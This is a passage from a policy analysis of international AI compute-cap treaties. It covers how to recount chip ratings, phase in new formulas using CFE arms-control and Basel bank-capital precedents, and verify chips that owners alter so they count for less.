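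All 11 members who voted wanted estimation to be the preferred option after a merger or similar change, and nine of 11 wanted it for other events. Some had warned that estimates are hard to audit. That would be a bigger problem for treaty inspectors than for accountants, because inspectors can check serial numbers but can't verify an extrapolation in the same way.

Disclosing that there was no recalculation had much less support. Three of ten members wanted to keep it as an option after a merger, and five did not. GHG Protocol staff said it gives companies an "easy out". In a treaty, it would mean leaving undocumented chips at their old ratings with a note in the register. B's Zs would then count for 0.6 without records and 0.8 with them, so B would gain by losing the records.

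Seven of ten members supported choosing a later base year after a merger. The equivalent under the treaty would be a fresh count of every chip on a new date. That would give a sound total in the new units, but not the matching total in the old units that the parties need to convert the cap by either the own-ratio rule or the common factor. They would probably have to negotiate the cap again.

The staff arranged these options in a decision tree. A company uses activity data if it has them, or a proxy if it does not. If it has neither, it considers a new base year when the change is very large, and discloses that it has not recalculated when the change is smaller. Eight of nine members accepted the tree with minor edits. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #11* (2025) shows that by December the group had still not decided whether to require estimation,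 or whether it was ever acceptable not to recalculate.

Chips found after a recount belong in both the old and new totals. Suppose B discovers 100,000 unregistered Zs after the parties have restated its cap by its own ratio. Adding the Zs to both totals makes the ratio 1,240,000 ÷ 960,000 and the cap 1,291,667. If the secretariat adds them only to the new total, the ratio becomes 1,240,000 ÷ 900,000 and the cap rises to 1,377,778, which mistakenly gives B an extra 86,111 units of allowance.

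A treaty could also set a default rating for undocumented chips at the top of the plausible range, for example by treating every unidentified accelerator as the highest-rated model that fits its size and power use. This would give owners a reason to find their invoices. Of the 47 experts who responded to a GHG Protocol survey, 43 supported guidance on when to use conservative methods, though opponents objected that these methods bias the result. In a treaty, the default would arguably be meant to bias the count somewhat against parties with poor records.

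### Ratings that change with software

The specifications in the register stay the same as long as the hardware does, but ratings based on measured performance would still change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using MLPerf, an industry set of speed tests for AI training and inference, to define which chips a registry covers. Manufacturers submit MLPerf results in regular rounds, and the results depend on their software as well as their chips.

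The H100's benchmark results improved substantially while its TPP stayed at 15,824. By Nvidia's account, 512 H100s completed MLPerf's GPT-3 training test 27 per cent faster in June 2024 than a year earlier. Inference improved far more. Between the September 2023 and March 2024 rounds, Nvidia's H100 results on GPT-J, a small language model, rose 2.4-fold for work processed in bulk and 2.9-fold for requests arriving at random, as from users. Nvidia mostly credited a new software library for the inference gains.

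Parties that want measured ratings could deal with this in three ways.

If laboratories test every chip with software from a fixed date, they can compare results from different years. But software from 2023 may not run on a chip designed in 2027, and Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different software. The ratings would also match what the machines can do less closely over time.

A treaty could fix each chip's rating at its first test. The register would stay stable, and owners would know what a chip will count for when they buy it. The drawback is that first tests often use immature software. If Nvidia had sold the H100's silicon under a new name in June 2024, the new chip would have been rated 27 per cent above the H100 on the training test. A manufacturer could also submit a chip early, with poor software, to get it a permanently low rating.

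Regular re-testing keeps ratings accurate, but a party could go over its cap because a company in another country released a software update, even if the party had not installed it. Owners and manufacturers would also have a reason to keep their best software from the testers.

Re-testing causes another problem if the treaty counts in H100-equivalents, because the H100 always counts as 1. When it gets faster, the rating of any chip that has not sped up as much falls. In the running example, suppose new software makes A's chips 27 per cent faster, including the reference chip X. A's total stays at 950,000 units. B's falls from 900,000 to about 709,000, and its headroom almost triples, even though its chips have not changed. The parties can prevent this by defining the unit as a fixed amount of work per second, such as the reference chip's result on a named date. A's total would then rise by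 27 per cent to 1,206,500, well over its cap.

Fixing the rating after a delay is probably the best compromise. For its first year, a new chip model could count at a provisional rating based on its specifications. A test could then set its permanent rating, since the largest software gains have usually come by then. Later gains would go uncounted, as they do under TPP.

Even a chip's specifications can change after it is sold. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention Intel's On Demand scheme, which lets the company switch on features of its Xeon processors remotely. A manufacturer could sell an accelerator with part of its circuitry disabled and enable it later, which would raise its true TPP. The register should therefore record the speed the hardware can reach with everything switched on, or at least which features were disabled at registration.

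## Phasing in new ratings

Even with good records, the parties may not want a recount to take full effect in one day. A transition period of several years gives owners time to retire some chips and change their orders for others. To set one up, the parties have to agree on:

- how much notice owners get between the adoption of a revision and its effective date;
- the effective date itself, when ratings start to change;
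- the schedule on which they change;
- the rating for chips that owners buy in the meantime;
- whether the register shows totals under one formula or both until the transition ends.

The simplest schedule is a straight line. If the transition lasts T years and t years have passed since the effective date, then

rating at time t = old rating + (t ÷ T) × (new rating − old rating)

Over four years, the rating of party B's Z chips would rise by 0.05 a year and that of its W chips by 0.025. The last column of the table assumes that B also retires 100,000 W chips a year and buys nothing.

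| Years after effective date | Z rating | W rating | B's total, same chips | B's total, retiring Ws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.525 | 965,000 | 912,500 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.550 | 1,030,000 | 920,000 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 1,095,000 | 922,500 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 1,160,000 | 920,000 |

If B does nothing, its total rises by 65,000 units a year and passes the cap of 1,000,000 after about a year and a half. If it retires the Ws, its total stays well below the cap, but it loses 400,000 chips, a quarter of its stock. Retiring only about 66,700 Ws a year would bring its total to 1,000,000 at the end of the fourth year, without exceeding the cap before then.

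### Changes that take effect at once

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a procedure for changing definitions, but no schedule for the chip owners affected by a change. Under Article III, a technical body proposes changes to technical definitions through its Director-General, and any member of the Executive Council can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone and immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could end it by refusing. Article III does not address whether the Director-General could then adopt the same change again.

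The powers for urgent cases cover the size of a cluster but do not mention the formula that converts chips into H100-equivalents. Sometimes this makes no difference. Halving the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, which Scher and colleagues think might be necessary, has the same effect on a room of chips as doubling every rating. But a new formula that raised only some chips' ratings would probably have to go through the ordinary procedure.

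Owners have little time to comply with an urgent change. Article V allows 120 days from the agreement's entry into force for registering large clusters and moving them into declared facilities. Neither article sets a period for clusters that a later change brings under the agreement.

Suppose a company has two eight-chip H100 servers in one building, which is lawful at a limit of 16. If the Director-General lowers the limit to 8, the company has an undeclared cluster that same day. It cannot put the servers in separate buildings, because Article V forbids parties from splitting up chips so that they fall outside the definition. Moving them to a declared facility requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, unless the move qualifies as an emergency. Almost half of the thirty days would pass before the servers could leave, and if the Council then rejected the change, the company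 would have moved them for nothing.

The drafters could fix this by requiring newly covered owners to register immediately, but giving them a new 120-day period to consolidate that starts only when the Council approves the change.

Scher and colleagues discuss a staged deadline for the agreement's first months. Parties might have 10 days to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, with later deadlines for smaller ones. They acknowledge that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips. The same concern applies to a revision that lowers the limit, since the smallest clusters are the easiest to hide and would have the latest deadlines.

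### Forty months for tanks

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in November 1990, is the best arms control example of a staged reduction. It limits each alliance to 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and it has similar limits for armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. States had 40 months from entry into force to get down to their limits, with two deadlines on the way. If party B had to remove its excess of 160,000 units on the same timetable, it would have to retire the following numbers of chips:

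| Deadline | Share of the reduction | B's units | Equivalent in Z chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 16 | 25% | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Month 28 | 60% | 96,000 | 120,000 |
| Month 40 | 100% | 160,000 | 200,000 |

Reductions started slowly partly to help the inspectors. States had 30 days to announce how much they would reduce, and for the first 120 days each could work at only two reduction sites instead of the usual 20, while other states checked the starting figures. The percentages also applied to each category separately, so a state could not meet an early deadline by destroying its artillery and keeping its tanks.

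Article VIII of the CFE treaty set each state's required reduction as its holdings minus its ceiling, counting its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were greater. A state that acquired more tanks after signing therefore had more to destroy. A state that had fewer by the time the treaty took effect still had to work from the higher figure, so it got no credit for tanks it had removed in some other way.

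An item counted towards the percentages only once the state had carried out a listed procedure and notified the others. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (copy held by the Federation of American Scientists) describes these procedures in detail. One way to destroy a tank, for example, involves cutting through the gun barrel and removing sections of the hull. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips likewise count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, so B could not bring its total down to 920,000 by switching off 400,000 Ws and storing them.

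The CFE treaty phased in the reductions but not the count. Each state's excess was known in full within a month, and the transition only determined how quickly the state had to remove it. If the parties phase in ratings, the register shows B at 965,000 after one year, which appears to be within its cap. Under the CFE approach, it would show 1,160,000 from the first day, with a timetable for reductions. A would probably prefer the CFE approach, because it could see B's actual position and B would have to start reducing earlier. B might find it hard to explain at home why it had agreed to a rule that put it publicly over the limit.

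The timetable mostly worked. The treaty entered into force provisionally in July 1992, and by the November 1995 deadline the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 items. Russia still had too much equipment on the northern and southern flanks of the treaty area, and in 1996 the parties gave it until May 1999 to comply there.

### How bank regulators phase out old capital

Bank capital rules, like a compute cap, multiply holdings by weights that regulators sometimes revise. Each loan or other asset has a weight based on its risk, and a bank must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, in proportion to the weighted total. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards, which have no legal force until its members adopt them.

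After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee decided that some instruments banks had counted as capital were too weak to absorb losses. Its *Transitional arrangements* phased them out in ten annual steps. From 1 January 2013, a bank could count them up to 90 per cent of the amount it had outstanding on that date. The limit then fell by 10 percentage points a year, reaching zero in 2022.

The limit applied to a bank's old instruments as a group, and it was calculated from the starting amount even after the bank redeemed some of them. A bank that had 100 million dollars of old instruments in 2013 and redeemed half of them by the end of 2016 could count the remaining 50 million in full in 2017, when the limit was 50 per cent.

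A treaty could use the same design for old chip ratings. It would count all of B's chips at their new ratings and subtract a credit. The credit would start at 260,000 units and shrink by a quarter of that amount each year, but it could never exceed the difference that the old ratings would make to the chips B still had. If B kept all its chips, its totals would be the same as under the straight-line formula, but retiring chips would lower them more. If B retired 100,000 Ws in the first year, its total at the end of that year would be 905,000 instead of 912,500, because each retired W would lower the total by its full 0.6 units instead of 0.525. This version therefore gives owners less reason to keep old chips running, and it prevents B from keeping a credit after scrapping its last old chip.

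Instruments generally qualified only if they were issued before 12 September 2010, more than two years before the phase-out began. If a bank materially changed the terms of an old instrument, the Committee treated it as a new one. A treaty might treat an upgraded chip the same way.

A later transition in the same chapter more closely resembles a change to a new chip formula. Accountants used to record a loss on a loan only when there was evidence that the borrower was in trouble, but newer accounting standards require them to record expected losses in advance. The change can lower a bank's measured capital overnight even though its loans have not changed. Supervisors may let the bank add back part of the fall, in amounts that decline in a straight line over no more than five years, but the bank must bear some of the effect from the start. Each country chooses whether to calculate the fall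 once, on the effective date, or to recalculate it as the bank's provisions change. The parties to a compute treaty would face a similar choice between a credit fixed on the effective date and ratings that change chip by chip.

The Committee also requires banks that use this relief to publish their "fully loaded" ratios, calculated without it. For B, the register would list 965,000 units after one year, with the fully loaded figure of 1,160,000 beside it. Publishing both figures would give A most of what it would get from the CFE method.

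### Purchases during the transition

B has 100,000 units of headroom on the effective date. If new chips also get the phased ratings, B can use that headroom to buy 166,667 Zs at 0.6 units each. By the end of the four years, these chips alone would add 133,333 units to B's total, bringing it to about 1,293,000. The transition would then have almost doubled the problem it was meant to solve.

Bank regulators dealt with this by applying the new rules to new instruments immediately. The Basel Committee's *Final elements of the reforms to raise the quality of regulatory capital* required any instrument a bank issued on or after 1 January 2013 to meet the new criteria to count. If new Zs likewise counted for 0.8 from the first day, B could buy fewer of them, but it would still end up at 1,260,000 because the Zs and Ws it already owned would keep rising towards their new ratings.

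A stricter rule would test purchases against the fully loaded total. A party above its cap on that measure could add chips only by retiring at least as many units, counted at the new ratings. B could replace old chips throughout the transition but could not expand, so its excess would never rise above 160,000 units. It would lose the use of its headroom on the effective date, which seems reasonable given that it would have four years to deal with the chips it already has. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council reinforce this rule by limiting annual chip production to what is needed for replacing old chips and for modest expansion.

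### Steps that produce a cliff

Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and the results are usually lower than the standard weights give. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an "output floor" to limit the difference. When the floor is fully in place, a bank's weighted total cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights produce. The Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements* set the floor at 50 per cent in 2023, 55 in 2024, 60 in 2025, 65 in 2026, 70 in 2027 and 72.5 in 2028.

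For chips, the equivalent would be to count a party at the larger of two figures:

counted total = larger of (old total) and (f × new total)

where f rises over time. Suppose f starts at 50 per cent and goes up by 10 points a year until it reaches 100. B's old total is 900,000, or 77.6 per cent of its new one, so the floor has no effect until f passes that level. B's counted total stays at 900,000 for two years, rises to 928,000 in the third, then to 1,044,000 and finally to 1,160,000. Almost all of the increase comes in the last two years.

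Banks could face a similar problem. *Output floor cliff edge effects threaten EU banks*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, warned that the phase-in might cause a sudden jump in the largest banks' requirements in 2027, near the end of the transition. A straight-line phase-in avoids the cliff because ratings start to move in the first year, and owners whose chips were only slightly undercounted see small changes from then on.

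National supervisors can also cap the increase that the floor causes at 25 per cent of the bank's previous total. In the Committee's example, a bank with a total of 76 goes no higher than 95 during the phase-in. A 25 per cent limit would hold B at 1,125,000 until the transition ended, when the last 35,000 units would be added at once. B would therefore still face a sudden increase, but it would be smaller and come later.

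### Transitions that run late

The output floor has been delayed repeatedly. The original timetable, in an earlier version of the Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements*, set the start for 1 January 2022. The Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce deferral of Basel III implementation* (2020) moved the start and end back by a year so that banks and supervisors could concentrate on Covid-19. The EU did not start until January 2025 and will reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. Britain plans to start in January 2027. The Basel Committee (2025) counted the floor as in effect in around 80 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025, almost eight years after the agreement.

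The United States has rejected the floor. Wilkes (2026) writes in *Europe's next chore* that this leaves the EU with difficult decisions. The American proposal for the rest of the package has no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, expect banks' risk teams to struggle to get the money and staff to begin work as a result. Chip owners would have the same difficulty if the treaty's parties adopted a revision without an effective date.

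European regulators now disagree about whether temporary relief should end at all. For several years, the EU's version of the floor gives lower weights to some mortgages and to companies without a credit rating. Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, reports that supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting the French regulator's push for lasting capital relief. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, finds that, of the reform options, making the transitional relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033.

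A long transition thus gives its beneficiaries years to campaign for an extension, and by the end there may be new governments that do not feel bound by the original bargain. The revision could reduce these risks somewhat by stating every step and the end date. If the Executive Council decides by consensus, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, an extension would then need A's consent, whereas B could block the transition if each step needed a new decision.

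### How long a transition should be

If the aim is to let B comply without scrapping working chips, the right length for the transition depends on how quickly its chips wear out. Suppose that chips last five years, that B has bought the same amount of computing power every year, and that it buys none during the transition. A fifth of its stock would then retire in the first year, which is more than its excess, so even a one-year transition would keep it under the cap.

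A country that is adding chips quickly needs a longer transition. If B's purchases had tripled every year, only about 3 per cent of its computing power would retire in the first two years and 11 per cent in the first three. With a four-year transition, its total would peak at about 996,000 units at the end of the second year, just under the cap. With a three-year transition, it would be about 38,000 units over the cap at that point. Four years is therefore close to the minimum for a fast-growing B, and it works only if B stops buying chips, which its cloud companies would oppose.

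Construction times are a better reason for advance notice than for a long phase-in. Large data centres commonly take one to three years to build, although xAI reported setting up its first cluster in Memphis in 122 days, inside an existing factory. Owners order chips, power equipment and buildings together, so a revision that took effect within a few months would affect data centres already designed around the old ratings. A year's notice would let owners change many of those orders, but it would also give them a year to buy chips under the old rules.

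In September 2010, the Basel Committee said that national authorities should impose shorter transitions where appropriate (announcement republished by ForexLive). Bank supervisors sometimes do, because a well-capitalised banking system benefits its own country. Under a compute cap, a party gains nothing by giving up its own relief early, so in practice each party would take the longest transition allowed.

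Everything so far assumes that the old formula was only inaccurate. If the parties revise it because it badly undercounted chips that could be used for something dangerous, a transition leaves those chips undercounted for years and makes the gap public. Under the straight-line schedule, the register understates B's computing power by 260,000 units at first, and by 195,000, 130,000 and 65,000 at the end of the first, second and third years. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the 65,000 units missing at the end of the third year could do the work that 1,755,000 would have done at the start. Their draft restricts research into better algorithms, so under it algorithms would probably improve much more slowly, but they would still improve.

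Phasing in a new rating is most dangerous where monitoring depends on the rating. Nvidia's H20 was rated 0.15 on processing power alone, and the memory limit that Scher and colleagues later added raised its effective rating to 1.2. If they had phased in that change over four years, a room could still have held 38 unmonitored H20s at the end of the first year. Those chips would have 3,648 GB of memory in total, almost three times what the new limit allows.

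The parties can avoid most of this by using different timetables for monitoring and for caps. They could start using the new ratings almost immediately to decide which clusters need inspection, with perhaps 120 days for owners to register and consolidate them, and move national totals to the new ratings over four years. Inspecting a room of H20s costs its owner far less than retiring them would, so the owner has a much weaker case for a long delay before inspections begin.

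## Removing chips from the count by altering and certifying them

A transition period gives B time, but B still has to shed 160,000 units by the end of it. It could do this without scrapping any chips if the treaty let it make some of them less capable and then count them for less, or not at all. Arms control negotiators have tried this with aircraft, helicopters, armoured vehicles and missile launchers.

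The CFE treaty has the most detailed rules, and its 40-month timetable also covered machines that states altered instead of destroying. The reduction rules had been fully tested long before Russia withdrew from the treaty in November 2023. Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that NATO members planned to suspend the treaty in response.

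### Disarming trainer aircraft

When the two alliances signed the treaty in 1990, the Warsaw Pact states held 8,372 combat aircraft against a limit of 6,800, according to figures on the Federation of American Scientists site. Some were two-seat versions of older fighters, which could carry weapons but were used mainly for training. The treaty let a state remove such aircraft from the count by disarming them, under conditions set out in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (copy on the same site).

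Only seven models qualified: the Su-15U, Su-17U, MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U and UIL-28. In the protocol, this list is "final and not subject to revision". According to a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists site, the negotiators never defined a combat-capable trainer. They agreed that two-seat versions of single-seat aircraft could be candidates and then bargained over which models to list. All seven belonged to the eastern side. NATO members could have proposed their own aircraft, such as two-seat F-16s, but considered them too valuable to disarm.

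The owner had to remove the weapon mounts, the panels for selecting and firing weapons, the aiming equipment, and the electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems with their antennae. It also had to disable any mount built into the airframe and pull out the weapon wiring or, where that was impractical, cut sections out of it. Navigation equipment could stay. An aircraft that had never had any of the listed parts needed only certification.

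At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, the state had to send the other states a diagram of its weapon systems, a list of the parts it would remove, and photographs of each part in place and of the same spot with the part removed. The other states could judge the method before anyone used it.

Inspectors had no right to watch the disarming, but they could check the result. The owner had to give at least 15 days' notice of a certification and could not refuse an inspection. These visits did not count against inspection quotas. A history on the Federation of American Scientists site describes inspectors entering cockpits and asking for panels to be removed to confirm that the equipment was gone.

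Each aircraft stayed in the count until its owner had completed the certification. Within seven days of finishing, the owner reported the serial numbers and the units that would receive the aircraft. Any state then had 30 days to declare an "ambiguity", which kept the aircraft in the count until the states resolved it. According to the commentary, one state could therefore delay or even prevent a reclassification by raising an ambiguity and declining to settle it. The owner could take the matter to the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee, but it decided by consensus.

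After certification, states still had to include disarmed trainer aircraft in the data they exchanged, and inspectors visiting a base could look inside the aircraft.

No state could reclassify more than 550 aircraft, of which at most 130 could be MiG-25Us. This was still a large concession. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) lists 6,611 Soviet combat aircraft, 1,461 more than the Soviet Union could keep, so reclassifying disarmed trainers could have met more than a third of the Soviet reduction. Because the list of eligible aircraft and the maximum number were both fixed, every other state knew before signing how large the exemption could be.

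### Helicopters and look-alikes

The helicopter rules allowed an altered helicopter to stay armed. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (Federation of American Scientists copy), a multi-purpose attack helicopter could become a combat support helicopter, which did not count. Its owner had to remove the mounts for guided weapons and the systems for aiming them, including the wiring. The helicopter could keep guns, unguided rockets and bombs because the aim was to remove only the guided weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Each converted helicopter needed its original serial number stamped permanently into a main part of the airframe.

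Specialised attack helicopters, designed mainly to use guided weapons, could not leave the count in this way. The one exception was for up to 100 Soviet Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters equipped for reconnaissance or for sampling chemical, biological or radioactive material. NATO had opposed the exception because the owner could quickly turn these back into attack helicopters, but Koulik and Kokoski report that NATO acknowledged the numbers were small. Any beyond the first 100 would have counted, whatever equipment they carried.

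Armoured vehicles posed another problem, because the same chassis can carry soldiers, radios or ammunition. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* counted every version of a listed personnel carrier, even one that could not carry troops, unless that version also appeared on a list of "look-alikes". The BTR-40 CP was exempt because it was on that list, but the BTR-40 and all its unlisted versions counted. The treaty defines a look-alike as a vehicle with the same chassis and a similar exterior, no gun of 20 millimetres or more, and an interior that its maker has built or modified so that an infantry squad cannot ride in it. States had to supply photographs of the interior.

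The look-alike rules removed far more machines from the count than the aircraft protocol could have. The Soviet army used most of its MT-LB armoured vehicles to tow anti-tank guns and wanted to leave them out of the treaty. NATO agreed not to count those that could no longer carry troops. To convert one, a crew took out the seats on the left side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The Soviet Union declared that by the day of signature it had done this to all but 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs. If the 8,900 converted vehicles had been counted, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 18,790 armoured vehicles instead of 9,890.

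Several of the treaty's methods left the owner with a usable machine, and most of them had a numerical limit.

| Method | What the owner kept | Limit per state |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming trainers | A training aircraft | 550 |
| Converting tanks to civilian use | A bulldozer, crane or fire engine | 5.7% of its tanks, up to 750, or 150 if that is more |
| Converting armoured vehicles to civilian use | Similar vehicles | 15% of its armoured vehicles, up to 3,000, or 150 if that is more |
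| Using aircraft for ground instruction | An aircraft for teaching | 5% of its combat aircraft |
| Converting multi-purpose helicopters | A helicopter without guided weapons | None |
| Modifying MT-LBs | An artillery tractor | None |

New models went through a separate procedure. A state that brought a new type or version into service had to notify the others and send photographs and technical data. Within 60 days, the states had to start updating the treaty's lists through the Joint Consultative Group. These updates were not amendments, so no parliament had to ratify them.

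### What happened to the aircraft

Published totals do not show how many trainers or helicopters changed category. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports reductions of 2,096 combat aircraft and 249 attack helicopters by November 1995, but it combines every method, from cutting up the airframe to disarming it. The aircraft total could include several hundred disarmed trainers, but it is not evidence that states used the whole allowance. Conversion was probably less important for helicopters, because neither alliance exceeded its helicopter limit in 1990.

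Wallner's account also shows how cost can weaken a standard. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the reduction rules explains that states had to reduce equipment in a way that ruled out restoring it for military use, unless a particular procedure allowed otherwise. Belarus stopped its reductions in February 1995, citing economic difficulties, and resumed in October after Germany promised help. Russia had separately promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals before signing. It managed about a third by the deadline and complained about the expense. In 1996 the other states agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave the equipment outdoors with the hoods raised until it decayed.

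### Bombers and submarines under New START

New START, the nuclear treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, produced the best-known dispute about altered weapons. It limited each side to 800 missile launchers and nuclear-capable heavy bombers, including those in reserve. Both had seven years from February 2011 to comply, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) records that they completed their reductions by 5 February 2018.

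The United States met the limit of 800 launchers and bombers partly by converting some of them. It altered 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, removing the equipment that enables nuclear arms and fitting a plate where the switch had been. It also disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, 56 in all, by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. It then declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Without these 97 conversions, it would have declared 897, 12 per cent over the limit.

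Russia said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were unable to carry nuclear weapons, and argued that American crews could reverse the changes. The United States replied that its procedures complied with the treaty, which did not require conversions to be irreversible. The two sides discussed the matter for years in the treaty's consultative commission but never settled it. They extended the treaty in 2021, and Russia raised the issue again when it suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

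The converted launchers stayed out of the count throughout. Under the CFE rule, Russia's objection would have kept them in the count and the United States over its limit until Russia was satisfied. If B alters its chips and A objects, the CFE rule leaves B in breach until A withdraws its objection, while the New START outcome lets B comply by a method that A does not trust. A compute treaty could give the decision to its technical body, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. The body would need to approve each alteration method only once for each chip model, so any objection would come before B had altered hundreds of thousands of chips.

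### What an owner can lower on an installed chip

A chip's specifications differ in how easily an owner can lower them and how easily it can raise them again.

| Attribute | Can the owner lower it? | How could the owner restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Yes, with a software setting or a power limit | By changing the setting |
| Number of working cores | Only with the manufacturer's help | By reloading software, unless the change is physical |
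| Memory size | Only by hiding part of it with software | By reloading software |
| Memory bandwidth | Yes, by slowing the memory | By changing the setting |
| Links between chips | Yes, by disabling ports or removing cables and switches | By refitting the parts |
| Cluster size | Yes, by moving servers apart | By moving them back |

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, is the easiest property of a chip to change. TPP is proportional to it, so halving the clock speed halves the operations a chip performs per second. But the register should record the speed that the hardware can reach with everything switched on, and if it does, a lower setting does not change the rating.

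Memory is the hardest to remove. On accelerators such as the H100, the memory stacks sit beside the processor in the same package, and removing one would almost certainly ruin the chip.

The links between chips are the closest equivalent of a weapon mount, because an inspector can see that a cable or switch is missing. Removing them would lower a chip's rating only if the formula included interconnect speed, and TPP does not. The parties could instead copy the helicopter rule and create a category for servers with no fast links to other servers. Such a server can still run a finished model for users, but it is much less useful for a large training run. But network cards and cables are cheap, and a technician can refit them almost as fast as remove them. Developers are also getting better at training across slow connections, the danger that led Scher and colleagues to limit memory as well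 as processing power.

Moving servers apart makes a cluster smaller but does not reduce the national total. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids it as a way of avoiding monitoring.

### Clearing B's excess

If B could halve the rating of a Z chip from 0.8 to 0.4, each altered chip would lower B's total by 0.4 units. B would have to alter 160,000 ÷ 0.4 = 400,000 chips to get down to its cap, or 10,000 chips a month over 40 months.

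Halving the rating is harder than halving the speed, however, because B's chips owe much of their new rating to memory. Suppose that the new formula gives speed a weight of three quarters and memory a quarter, relative to the reference chip X. Z has 0.6 times X's speed, which was its old rating. To reach 0.8 it must have 1.4 times X's memory:

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8

If B halves a Z's speed, the first term falls to 0.225 and the rating to 0.575. Memory contributes the other 0.35, so B could lower the rating to 0.4 only by cutting the chip to a ninth of its original speed.

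| What B does to each Z | Rating afterwards | Units freed per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraps it, or certifies it out of the count | 0 | 0.8 | 200,000 |
| Halves its rating | 0.4 | 0.4 | 400,000 |
| Halves its speed only | 0.575 | 0.225 | 711,112 |

If the formula multiplied speed and memory instead of adding them, with the same weights as exponents, halving the speed would lower a Z's rating to about 0.48. B would then need to alter only about 493,000 chips.

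By the treaty's measure, B has exactly 1,000,000 units whether it alters 400,000 Zs or scraps 200,000. The altered chips also take up twice as much space as the 200,000 intact chips that would provide the same number of units. Alteration makes sense for B if the chips still do some job well after losing a capability the treaty counts. The Soviet air force needed training aircraft whether or not they could drop bombs. Similarly, a cloud company might accept slow chips for small models that few people use at once.

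B might also want to keep the chips in case the treaty ends, which is A's main reason to object. If B restored all 400,000 chips, it would regain 160,000 units without buying anything. If it had scrapped 200,000 chips instead, it would have to manufacture or import replacements, which other countries could probably see.

How fast B could restore the altered chips depends on the alteration. If restoring a chip takes a technician one hour, a thousand technicians working eight hours a day would need 50 days to restore 400,000 chips. If the only obstacle is a software setting, B's engineers could change it across whole data centres in one night. The parties should therefore judge an alteration partly by how long it would take to reverse across the whole altered stock.

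They could also limit the number of chips that each party may alter. The 550 trainers were about 8 per cent of Soviet combat aircraft. The same share of B's 1,600,000 chips is about 133,000, and halving the ratings of that many Zs would remove only a third of B's excess.

### Showing that an alteration will last

A speed test shows what a chip can do on the day of the inspection, but not whether its owner could make it faster the following week. The CFE inspectors had an easier task because they could look behind a panel and see that the wiring was gone, whereas a slowed chip looks the same as a fast one.

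Advance notice of inspections worked well for aircraft, but it would make cheating easier with chips altered through software. Refitting weapon systems to a trainer and removing them again takes a lot of work, so 15 days' warning gave a cheating state limited ability to hide a violation. An owner that had restored its chips through software could slow them down again before the inspectors arrived. The treaty would need alterations that take longer to redo than the notice period, or inspections with almost no notice.

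Nvidia's attempt to limit its gaming cards shows how weak a software limit can be. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The next month Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had published software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Nvidia wanted the limit to hold and controlled the official software, whereas the maker of B's chips might be a company under B's jurisdiction.

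Physical changes are more convincing. Many chips contain fuses, tiny connections that a current can permanently break, which manufacturers use to switch off cores. If a chip's design allowed it, the manufacturer could supply a program that broke more fuses after sale. Inspectors would need to be confident that the broken fuses could not be bypassed, so the other side's engineers would want to study the design and test some altered chips to destruction. A company that guards its designs would find this request awkward, though the CFE states did exchange diagrams of their weapon systems.

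Ansari argues that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, because nobody can make it proof against a determined state. For installed chips, this could mean seals on server cases and on the ports used to change firmware, the chip's built-in software. The counters that already record an H100's operations would be less reliable, since the chip's designers made them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware. Purpose-built meters would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. They would be part of new chips, so the chips B already owns would not have them.

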